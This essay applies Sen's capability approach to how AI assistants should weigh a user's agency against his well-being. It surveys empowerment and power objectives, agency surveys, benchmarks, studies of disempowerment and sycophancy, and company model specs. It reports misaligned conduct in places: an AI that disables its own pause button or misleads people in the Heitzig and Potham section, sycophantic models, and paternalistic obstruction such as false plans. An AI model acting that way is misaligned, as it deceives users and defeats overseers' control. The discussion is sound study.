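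Such a small nudge matters because it always pushes in the same direction. Random pushes partly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push (the square root of 10,000). If each nudge is 1/200 the size of a push, 10,000 nudges add up to 50 times the size of one push. The simulation therefore shows how a slight but steady bias could build up. It doesn't show that Owen's assistant would have this effect, because the size of the nudge is an assumption and the simulated person has no friends or second thoughts to counteract it.

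As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose rewarding an AI both for satisfying a person's intention and, separately, for preserving the person's agency. They measure agency by adding up the value of the goals open to a person, taking into account how well the person can achieve each one. When an action sets a goal back, a penalty reduces that goal's contribution to the total. Suppose the schedule would lower the value of Owen's health from 6 to 4 and raise the value of his writing from 4 to 9. The simple total rises from 10 to 13. But if the penalty cuts the contribution of any goal that loses value to a tenth, the new total is 0.4 + 9 = 9.4, and the schedule counts as a loss of agency.

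The formula counts only goals that promote the person's own well-being, so in Sen's terms it measures something closer to well-being freedom than to agency. It may count Owen's writing, because writing is good for him, but not the miners' chance to read the book. An assistant trained with this penalty could discourage Owen from the project he cares about most, and its developers would still report that it had protected his agency.

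### Agency freedom and the empowerment objective

Agency freedom covers the goals Owen has now and others he may adopt later. The nearest idea in machine learning is the empowerment objective, which rewards an AI for increasing a person's influence over future states of the world. Its main attraction is that the AI doesn't have to work out what the person wants.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the underlying measure in 2005, for a single agent acting alone. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow:

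E = max I(A; S′), taken over all p(a)

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

- A is the action, or sequence of actions, and p(a) is the probability of choosing a particular one.
- S′ is the later state, and p(s′|a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a.
- p(s′) is the overall probability of state s′ across all the actions.
- The sum Σ runs over every pair of an action and a later state.

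Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over all the ways an agent could distribute its choices among the actions, because an agent who does the same thing every day may still be able to do something else.

Suppose Owen can send a chapter to his editor or hold it back, and the result is always what he decides. The maximum comes from choosing each option half the time, so p(s′) is 1/2 for each result, and his empowerment is log₂(1 ÷ 0.5) = 1 bit. If he is so tired that he clicks the wrong button one time in ten, his empowerment falls to 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If he is too tired to do better than chance, it is zero. So an assistant with this objective has some reason to protect Owen's sleep, because he has more control over the result when he is rested.

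But the formula doesn't account for whether the states are worth reaching, which is the fault Sen found in counting options. If a faulty program makes Owen delete one of his four folders of interviews and lets him choose which, his four actions lead reliably to four different states and give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits, twice as much as the choice about the chapter. Calculating further ahead helps a little, since losing the interviews would limit what he could do later. But two futures that leave him equally able to affect the world still get the same score, even if he would be glad to live in one and miserable in the other.

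Ellis and colleagues made this idea practical for language models that suggest computer code. They reasoned that a predictable step in writing a program has little influence on the rest of it, so the assistant should write that step and stop at the programmer's next real decision. Their method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in text a person has already written, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the person.

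In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than one that only limited the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. This suggests that an assistant can be more welcome when it does less. But the study was small, and every participant worked on one of two programming puzzles.

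Under the same method, the assistant might format Owen's references but leave him to decide how to tell the story of the pit disaster. But predictability is an imperfect guide to what matters. The dedication to his grandfather may be the easiest page in the book to predict, and he will still want to write it himself. The method also measures influence on a text, so it can't account for his sleep.

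Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead of information, and their 2026 paper names Sen's capability approach as its inspiration. They imagine every condition that a person might want to bring about, and measure power as

W = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the probability that the person would attain a particular goal if he had it, and the sum covers all possible goals. (The 2026 version also reduces C for delay.) Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits.

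The probabilities depend on how people actually behave, including their mistakes, so an AI with this objective will sensibly offer fewer options when having more would make people more likely to pick the wrong one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. That is about six options when β is 2 and about two when β is 1, so a rested Owen might get six possible schedules and an exhausted Owen two.

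Such an AI also has a reason to follow instructions, even though it never guesses anyone's goals. If Owen can count on getting a schedule when he asks for one, he can reach more goals than if the assistant does whatever it thinks best. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated world, where it didn't know where a person wanted to go. In all five runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door blocking the person's way and then move aside.

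The four-hour schedule is a harder case because it could leave Owen with less power later. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that cares about a person's future power to provide the means of self-harm only if it thinks the person is rational enough and will probably not come to harm. So an assistant could withhold the schedule because illness would put many possible goals out of Owen's reach, even if it had no view about whether sleep is good for him. This resembles Claassen's worry about governments that guarantee people's capabilities throughout their lives. An objective meant to avoid judgments about how people should live can still lead to paternalism about their later options.

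The objective also covers effects on other people. Suppose the schedule works only if Owen's sister takes over the care of their mother, which would leave her with no choices. In the simplest version of the 2025 formula, each person with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W) to the total. If Owen and his sister each have 1 bit, the total is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If she drops to 0 bits, her contribution is −1, so the total will be below −1 however much power Owen gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula so that no gain to someone who already has a choice could justify taking away another person's last choice.

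They acknowledge that the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour, or disable its own pause button, when this would increase people's total power. A more basic difficulty is that their measure counts all possible goals equally. Suppose the assistant has a spare hour. It could raise Owen's chance of finishing the book from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56 to the sum inside the logarithm. Or it could give him a 50% chance of reaching each of three goals that were out of his reach and that he has never thought about, such as learning to sail, which adds 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. By this measure the assistant should choose the second. Heitzig and Potham could reply that an assistant committed to following requests would let Owen decide how it spends the hour. That would not help if the assistant had to choose while he was asleep.

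## How agency and well-being have been measured, in surveys and in AI use

Training an assistant on any of the four measures, or checking how it affects its users, requires data that distinguish the four. Researchers who study poverty have long faced the same problem, because many development programmes are meant to increase people's agency as well as their income.

Well-being achievement is the easiest of the four to record. Surveyors can weigh a child, test whether an adult can read, or ask how long somebody slept. Well-being freedom is harder to observe. *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy* (Alkire, 2015) quotes a French government commission, on which Sen served, that warned against judging this freedom by achievements alone. A survey that counted calories would underrate the freedom of people who are fasting and overrate that of people whom a benevolent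 dictator feeds.

### What surveys of agency ask

When Alkire reviewed measures of agency in 2008, the most common ones were indirect. Researchers recorded things that people presumably need to have agency, such as literacy, land, tools or a radio. Two farmers with the same land and tools get the same score, even if one loves farming and the other wants to play the guitar in the city but stays because his parents are old. Country studies in Ethiopia, Nepal and Honduras used literacy and income as signs of agency. Researchers also use these figures to measure poverty, so they could not use them to test whether agency reduces it.

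The Demographic and Health Surveys measure agency more directly. An interviewer asks each woman to say who usually decides about her earnings, her husband's earnings, her health care, large purchases, daily purchases and visits to her family. She can answer that she does, her husband does, they decide together or somebody else does.

These answers show who has control. They reveal little about effective freedom unless the interviewer also asks whether the woman could decide if she wished, and they don't show whether her decisions have any effect. Alkire found that existing measures capture control much better than effective freedom, which is harder to measure because a researcher has to predict what other people would do. She suggests using Bandura's method of asking people how sure they are that they can bring something about, alone or as part of a group. But people can be wrong about their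 own power, so she also wants objective indicators.

Alkire's second finding is that the measures she reviewed cover goals that expand a person's own well-being freedom, directly or through her family, her community or people she sympathizes with, but leave out commitments such as saving a rainforest or caring for orphans. She considers this a natural focus for studies of how people escape poverty. But the measures would miss most of what matters to Ruth. She would get the highest score because she decides about her own earnings, purchases and health care, and that score would stay the same even if the hospital closed the maternity ward and banned all protest.

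In most surveys, researchers also choose the goals for the respondent. Alkire distinguishes ability, which is whether people can act on what researchers presume they have reason to value, from autonomy, which is whether they can act on what they themselves value. If a woman votes only because a militia ordered her to, she has the ability to vote but isn't acting autonomously.

### The Relative Autonomy Index

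The Relative Autonomy Index measures autonomy by asking people why they do things. It comes from self-determination theory, a branch of psychology that Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. A respondent considers one area of her life at a time, such as paid work, household duties or taking part in groups, and says how far she agrees with various reasons for what she does there. In the version that EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures, describes, the answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researcher averages the answers for each type of reason and calculates

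RAI = 3A − 2E − I

- A is the average for autonomous reasons, such as thinking the activity valuable.
- E is the average for external reasons, such as rewards or orders.
- I is the average for "introjected" reasons, meaning pressure that a person has taken on board, such as fear of what others will think.

Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth why she campaigns.

| Reason | Type | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
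| Other people tell her to | External | 1 |
| She gets some reward for it | External | 1 |
| Others would think badly of her if she stopped | Introjected | 2 |
| She thinks it is valuable | Autonomous | 4 |
| She thinks it is right, whether or not others agree | Autonomous | 4 |
| She enjoys it | Autonomous | 1 |

Her averages are A = 3, E = 1 and I = 2, so her score is 9 − 2 − 2 = 5. The index runs from −9 to +9, and a negative score means pressure outweighs a respondent's own reasons. Because the weights add up to zero, a respondent who agrees equally with every statement scores 0.

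If Ruth enjoyed campaigning as much as she valued it, A would be 4 and her score would be 8. The index therefore gives a lower score to a commitment a person doesn't enjoy than to one she does, even when she endorses both equally. That makes sense for a psychologist who studies motivation, but Sen would not count Ruth as less of an agent for finding campaigning dull.

The index measures whether a person's reasons for acting are her own, which is part of what makes a goal an agency goal. It doesn't directly measure any of Sen's four categories. Ruth would score 5 whether the ward survived or closed, and whether or not she had any other way to spend her evenings.

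*Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad and its Associations with Breastfeeding Practices* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2015) used the index in a nationally representative survey and found that women had less autonomous motivation than men, on average, in all eight areas studied. The index can also miss a lack of autonomy. In research in Kerala that Alkire describes, most women deeply valued their household duties as part of being a good woman. The researchers wondered how far the women had adapted to a life with few alternatives, which a high score can't show.

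### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, described by Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues in a paper of the same name, combines several kinds of information into one number. It covers five domains: decisions about farm production, access to and decisions about resources such as land, control over income, leadership in the community, and use of time. Interviewers question women and men in the same households. One threshold defines having enough in a domain, such as enough say over income, and another defines how much a woman needs across all five domains to count as empowered.

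The main part of the index, 90% of the total, is the share of women who are empowered plus a partial score for the rest. If 40 of 100 women are empowered and the other 60 have enough in half the domains on average, this part is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The remaining 10% compares women with the men in their households. If 70% of the women are empowered or do at least as well as the men, and the others fall short by 20% on average, this part is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. The whole index is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.94, or about 0.72.

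*The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which helped design the index, describes it as a measure of women's "control over critical parts of their lives". The questions about production, resources and income therefore come closest to measuring agency freedom, but mainly in the form of control. Leadership can also serve goals beyond a woman's own household. Time use belongs partly to well-being achievement, because a woman who works sixteen hours a day is badly off even if she makes every decision on the farm.

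Mixing these domains can hide a conflict between agency and well-being. Suppose a woman who isn't yet empowered starts leading a village water committee and loses her only free hours. She now has enough in the leadership domain but no longer in the time domain. The two domains have equal weight, so her partial score stays the same, although she has made a sacrifice much like Ruth's. A researcher has to report the domains separately to see that sacrifice.

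### Agency and satisfaction in the same people

Some surveys measure both agency and well-being in the same people. Welzel and Inglehart (2010) used interviews with about 250,000 adults in 89 countries to relate happiness to a feeling of agency, according to *Correlational findings* in the World Database of Happiness. The interviewers asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they felt they had over their lives.

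Values Surveys' *Autonomy & well-being*, an unsigned analysis, reports a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect) between average felt freedom and average life satisfaction across 107 countries. But the same relationship may not hold between individuals within a country. For example, two people in one country might rate their freedom at 3 and 5 and their satisfaction at 5 and 3, while two in another rate their freedom at 7 and 9 and their satisfaction at 9 and 7. Average freedom and average satisfaction would then be equal in each country, at 4 in the first and 8 in the second, even though the freer person in each country is less satisfied.

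The same analysis also estimates the link between felt freedom and life satisfaction across individuals, after allowing for money and health. The coefficient is about 0.20 in the poorest economies and 0.36 in rich ones, so people who feel freer tend to be more satisfied. This doesn't show that agency and well-being are the same. Life satisfaction isn't well-being in Sen's sense, and a cheerful person may give high answers to both questions. The question about choice and control also doesn't mention goals, so a high answer could reflect freedom to rest as easily as freedom to campaign.

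*Happy Peasants and Frustrated Achievers?*, which uses the Gallup World Poll, distinguishes people's day-to-day feelings from their judgments of their lives as a whole, and finds that people can score poorly on the first and well on the second. Ruth might report bad days and a good life, and a survey with only one of these questions would miss the difference. The paper also finds that agency matters more to the life evaluations of people with more means.

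### Women's literacy and child survival in India

Sen often cites research on India when he argues that women's agency benefits others as well as themselves. Murthi, Guio and Drèze (1995), in *Mortality, Fertility, and Gender Bias in India*, compared districts in the 1981 census. They treated female literacy and women's paid work as signs of women's agency, and found that agency reduced child mortality, fertility and gender inequality in child survival.

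In *Development as Freedom*, Sen reports that, other things being equal, raising female literacy from 22% (the national figure in 1981) to 75% would lower predicted deaths before the age of five from 156 to 110 per thousand. Raising male literacy over the same range would lower them from 169 to 141. Halving poverty would lower them only from 156 to 153.

These predictions come from comparing districts at one time, and districts where more women can read may also have better clinics or local governments. Drèze and Murthi (2000), in *Fertility, education and development*, added data from 1991. They found that women's education was the most important factor in fertility differences between districts and over time, while male literacy and poverty reduction had no significant association with fertility. Following the same districts over ten years makes it less likely that a fixed local feature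 explains the result, but the later study covers births rather than deaths.

Literacy is also the kind of indirect measure that Alkire criticises. A mother who can read may save her child because she can insist on a trip to the doctor, or because she can follow the instructions on a medicine packet. Only the first involves a greater say in the household, since the second might happen even if her husband still made every decision.

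But even a perfect measure of agency would show only that agency is useful. Suppose a vaccine prevented the same 46 deaths per thousand in a district where female literacy did not rise. The vaccine would be as good as the schools if judged by child mortality alone. Someone who thinks the women in that district still lack something important must value their literacy or their agency for its own sake, and mortality figures can't support or refute that view. Sen claims that agency is both useful and valuable for its own sake, but the Indian data support only the claim that it is useful.

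### How assistants behave in tests

AI researchers have begun to measure support for agency by testing assistants rather than questioning users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the requests, and OpenAI's o3 marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

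| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something the assistant needs to know | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
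| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, but not the answer itself | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to become, for example, a romantic partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

Scores differed widely between companies. Anthropic's Claude models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores also changed sharply between versions. Several Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. On clarifying questions, the newest models scored between 62% and 81%, far above most older ones. The newest models tested were from the summer of 2025, and given these changes, their scores are a poor guide to later models.

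To check o3's marking, 468 people rated 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human rating at 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. So o3 matched average opinion better than a typical rater did, but people disagree a good deal about what supports agency.

The benchmark, like the surveys that Alkire reviewed, emphasizes control. An assistant gets a high score for handing an important decision back to a user who has asked it to decide, although on Sen's view a person can delegate a decision without losing her freedom. Sturgeon and colleagues have a reasonable defence, which is that nobody should rely on today's assistants for such decisions after a single message. An assistant that knows so little about a user can hardly decide as she would. The defence would be weaker for an assistant that had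 worked with her for years.

The test of value manipulation also sets a low standard for what counts as an agency goal. An assistant scores well for accepting a user's love of palindromes, whether or not the user has reason to put it above money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid requests that might trigger a model's safety rules.

In Sen's terms, most of the six behaviours bear on agency freedom, since they leave decisions to the user or improve what she can do later. Clarifying questions also bear on agency achievement, because an assistant can serve Owen's goal better if he has told it what his deadline is for. But the benchmark measures assistants' replies to single English messages from invented users, so it can't show whether anyone gained or lost agency. Sturgeon and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool and warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

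### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, analyses 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

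The researchers look for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. An assistant could give a user false beliefs, replace her value judgments with its own, or take over actions that ought to express her values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what she did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. This risk arose mostly because assistants agreed with what users already believed, such as stories of persecution, and seldom because assistants invented facts. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

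In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted against their own values. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the assistant.

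The study's definition leaves out much of what Sen's four measures cover. It concerns what happens to a user's beliefs, judgments and actions, not what she is able to do, so losing a skill through reliance on AI counts only if it damages one of those three. Failing while acting on her own values doesn't count as disempowerment either, so the study would record no problem if Owen used Claude wisely and the miners never got their book. Like the Relative Autonomy Index, it mainly tests whether people's goals and actions are their own. It touches on agency achievement where the goal is to act in character, as with the regretted messages, but it doesn't measure well-being or either kind of freedom.

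Users' ratings were a poor warning sign. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the share of thumbs up was above average for all three kinds of risk. The share was well below average when a user appeared to have acted against her values, since many of these users had expressed regret. But it was still above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

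In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, because the models, the users and the people who chose to leave ratings may all have changed. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The researchers also tested whether training would make disempowering answers more common. Developers often score answers during training with a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 requests that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used a standard preference model to pick the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. So this preference model didn't favor such answers the way users seemed to, but using it to pick answers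 did little to reduce them.

### Experiments on sycophancy

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used experiments to test whether sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear, causes harm. Observing conversations can't settle this, because agreeable answers may merely attract people who are already in trouble. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a quarrel. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average 51% of a model's replies said the writer was not.

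The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most people would blame them, and read either a sycophantic answer or a more critical one. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
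|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants in both experiments nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence of the three AI studies that an assistant's manner changes what people intend to do. Whether the change is a loss of agency depends on what the participants had reason to do. If someone was in the wrong and cares about her friend, she has reason to apologise, and flattery has steered her away from one of her own goals. She may have no such reason if she was in the right. The forum's verdict helps to settle who was in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had heard the other side of the real ones.

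The experiments also bear on well-being, because friendship is a functioning and a lasting quarrel can damage it. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised or kept a friend. *Who's in Charge?* cites two longer randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being from using AI.

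### What the AI studies don't record

None of the three AI studies measures well-being freedom. To measure it, researchers would need to know which good lives were open to a user and whether the assistant added or removed any. A transcript of Owen's request contains his deadline and his four hours' sleep, but probably not the unpaid leave he could have taken. The studies also don't record whether users' projects succeed, or how much more users could do a year later.

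A trial could cover all four by questioning people outside the conversation. Researchers could randomly give people like Owen one of two assistants, and ask them beforehand to write down their main goals, including goals for other people. Ten weeks later they could collect the following:

| Measure | What the researchers would find out about Owen |
|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | How he slept, from a wrist monitor, and how his health and friendships are |
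| Well-being freedom | Whether he could have taken leave or moved his deadline, and whether he knew |
| Agency achievement | Whether the miners have the book, according to the miners |
| Agency freedom | Whether he could now take on another history, and whether he could have changed course halfway |

Owen's answers about freedom would be the least reliable, because they concern what would have happened if he had chosen differently. The researchers could check some of his answers with his employer, who knows whether the leave was really on offer.

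## Which of the four an assistant should follow when a project harms its user

Even after a perfect trial of this kind, Owen's assistant would still have to decide how to answer him on the night he asks for the four-hour schedule, because what he wants for the book conflicts with what is good for his health.

The assistant could help Owen by writing the schedule, or warn him that ten weeks of short nights may slow his writing. It could also openly decline to write the schedule. Or it could obstruct him by making the project harder, for example by locking the manuscript at midnight or presenting a seven-hour plan as the fastest possible. The false plan is worse than an open refusal because Owen won't look elsewhere for a plan he thinks he already has. Other people mostly owe him non-interference with his projects and only sometimes assistance, so obstructing him needs a much stronger justification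 than declining.

### Four positions

On the agency position, the assistant should follow Owen's agency freedom, because competent adults run their own lives. He knows how he copes with short nights, how many of the miners are still alive and what the book means to him. Even if the assistant knew more about sleep than he does, it would have no more authority over his evenings than Ruth's sister had over Ruth's car keys.

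Concern for Owen's agency could also lead an assistant to withhold the schedule to protect his future freedom, as it might under Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge which actions would reduce people's long-term agency. They are writing about superhuman AI, not today's chatbots, but their proposal shows how concern for agency can lead to a machine making the decision. To avoid this, defenders of the agency position have to let Owen decide how much of his future freedom to give up.

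The well-being position starts from trust. People tell assistants about their debts, their insomnia and their marriages, sometimes before they have told anyone else. A company that invites people to confide in its assistant takes on some responsibility for them. This is a good reason for the assistant to care about Owen's health, but a weaker one for overruling him. A defendant also trusts his lawyer to look after his interests, but he still decides whether to plead guilty, and the lawyer's job is to tell him if he is making a terrible choice. The well-being position is most convincing for people who can't currently judge for themselves.

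Under a combined position, the assistant would help with the project while protecting the user's well-being freedom. It would give Owen his schedule, tell him about unpaid leave, suggest a date for reviewing the plan, and arrange the chapters so that he could stop halfway with something to show the miners. These steps would barely hinder the project, and they fit Sen's view that other people owe competent adults the opportunity to live well rather than the result. But some projects take away that opportunity. A woman who sells her house to pay for a film can't make the film and keep the house, so her assistant would have to put one of them first.

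The role position extends Sen's idea that the right measure depends on the purpose of the assessment. A tutor's purpose is to help a student learn, so it may refuse to write her essay. If Owen is working at three in the morning, a health adviser should bring up sleep, but a general writing tool should correct his commas without mentioning the hour. Users then know what to expect. But a general assistant may play all three roles within an hour, and the company that deploys an assistant usually chooses its role. A betting company could tell its assistant to help customers bet. The role position therefore needs a minimum standard that no assigned role can override, which has to come from one of the other positions.

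### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid paternalism, OpenAI made as many rules as possible into defaults that users could change. It also gave developers' instructions more authority than users', trusting that developers who restricted people too much would lose out to competitors. Competition does little to protect the betting company's customers, who may like what harms them.

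In October 2026, OpenAI rearranged the Model Spec under five headings (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm low, to be honest and open, to support people's agency and to act with care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, which is close to Sen's agency achievement. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to Sen's agency freedom.

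OpenAI defines "care" as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An accountant can show this kind of care without asking whether her client is sleeping well, even though the word suggests a concern for well-being.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage most relevant to Owen's case. OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". So the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, and help her think about it, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This allows the assistant to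 warn Owen but not to lock his manuscript.

Welfare can still override a request. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI cited instructions for self-harm as an example of a direct conflict between empowering a user and preventing harm, and said that some categories of request require a refusal or a safer answer. Users and developers cannot override what OpenAI calls root-level rules, which then included rules against causing direct physical harm. The new edition keeps this hierarchy, although Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI puts less emphasis on physical harm when explaining the purpose of root-level rules.

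Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which underwent a major revision in January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. A Lawfare article counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude has to weigh, and quotes "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing" among the document's core values. The article criticizes Anthropic for listing the values in no particular order and leaving Claude to balance them.

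In the January version of its guidance, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh welfare against autonomy when someone asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only that person, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing and accept only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should provide basic safety information or direct the person to emergency services, regardless of instructions from the company deploying it.

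Both companies therefore put agency first in most cases. OpenAI's Spec is closest to the agency position, but adds warnings. Anthropic's constitution is closer to the combined position, because it gives independent weight to the user's long-term good. Either document would support giving Owen his schedule along with a plain comment about sleep.

The companies differ more in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result, and that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Owen could more easily predict the answers of a model that follows rules, but a model with more discretion might do better if nobody had foreseen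 his situation when writing the rules.

Neither document guarantees that models will behave as it describes. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anthropic also accepts that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

### Five cases

Owen's request is fairly easy to judge, because he has thought about it and can recover from a bad fortnight. Other requests differ in whether the person has thought about the goal, understands the harm and could reverse it, and in how much the assistant can find out.

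An aid worker has accepted a six-month posting near a front line. She asks for a packing list and a plan for letting her flat. She says she has discussed the posting with her family for weeks and has worked in two other war zones, so her goal looks considered. She knows she could be killed. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to make sure that a person understands it, but it is not a further reason to refuse to help once they do.

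The assistant can't judge how dangerous the town is this week, but her employer's security staff probably can. The assistant can mention things she may have missed, such as travel insurance that excludes war zones, a will, and fixed times for calling home. If it refused to write the packing list, she would still go, but less well prepared.

A student has three weeks to finish her thesis and wants a plan that allows her four hours' sleep a night. She has good reason to want the degree, but sleeping so little is only a means to it, and she may be wrong that it will help. Tired people work slowly and make mistakes that take time to correct. If the plan would produce a worse thesis, she would lose sleep without advancing her own goal, and the assistant can point this out without asking her to care more about her health.

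The assistant also has unusually good evidence because it is reading her drafts. If the pages she writes at three in the morning need twice as many corrections as the ones from the afternoon, it can show her both. It can also suggest that she ask for an extension while there is still time. If she has considered all this and still wants the plan, the assistant should write it. It needn't repeat the same warning every night, but it should warn her again if she mentions nodding off while driving, since that also endangers other people.

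**A hunger striker** on the eighteenth day of a protest outside an embassy asks how to limit the damage to his body. He says he has published his demands and set a date for reviewing the strike, which both suggest that he has thought his goal through. But the assistant can't verify his account. The same message could come from someone with an eating disorder, or from a striker whose comrades are pressing him to continue. Under the Declaration of Malta, doctors should speak to strikers in private to check for such pressure, but an assistant can't tell whether he is alone.

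The assistant should ask, but it can give the most important information before the user answers. A long fast can cause lasting damage to the brain and nerves through lack of thiamine, a vitamin. Eating normally again too soon can be fatal, so he needs a doctor both during the strike and when it ends. This applies to anyone who has eaten nothing for eighteen days, whatever the reason. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Refusing to discuss starvation at all would break that promise.

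Withholding safety information from the hunger striker is an unreliable way to end the strike and makes every day of it more dangerous, although the information may help him fast longer. The harm also becomes harder to reverse with time, and he may become too confused to make decisions. The assistant should encourage him to tell a doctor now, in writing, what he wants done if that happens.

A gambler tells his assistant on Sunday that he has lost £6,000 on football, wants to stop, and never wants its help with a bet again. On Thursday night he asks it to put £500 on a match. He is like the unwilling addict described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1971, who has a desire he doesn't want to act on. He considered betting and rejected it, so it isn't one of his agency goals. Respect for his agency and concern for his well-being are both reasons to refuse to place the bet.

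OpenAI's new Spec includes a milder version of this case, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should check with him and order the cake if he confirms it's an exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without checking.

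One question is enough when the user wants a cake, but the gambler would immediately say yes. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to set a rule for themselves in advance that at least takes considerable effort to undo. For example, members of Gamstop, a British scheme that blocks people from gambling websites, choose a period of at least six months and can't cancel it early.

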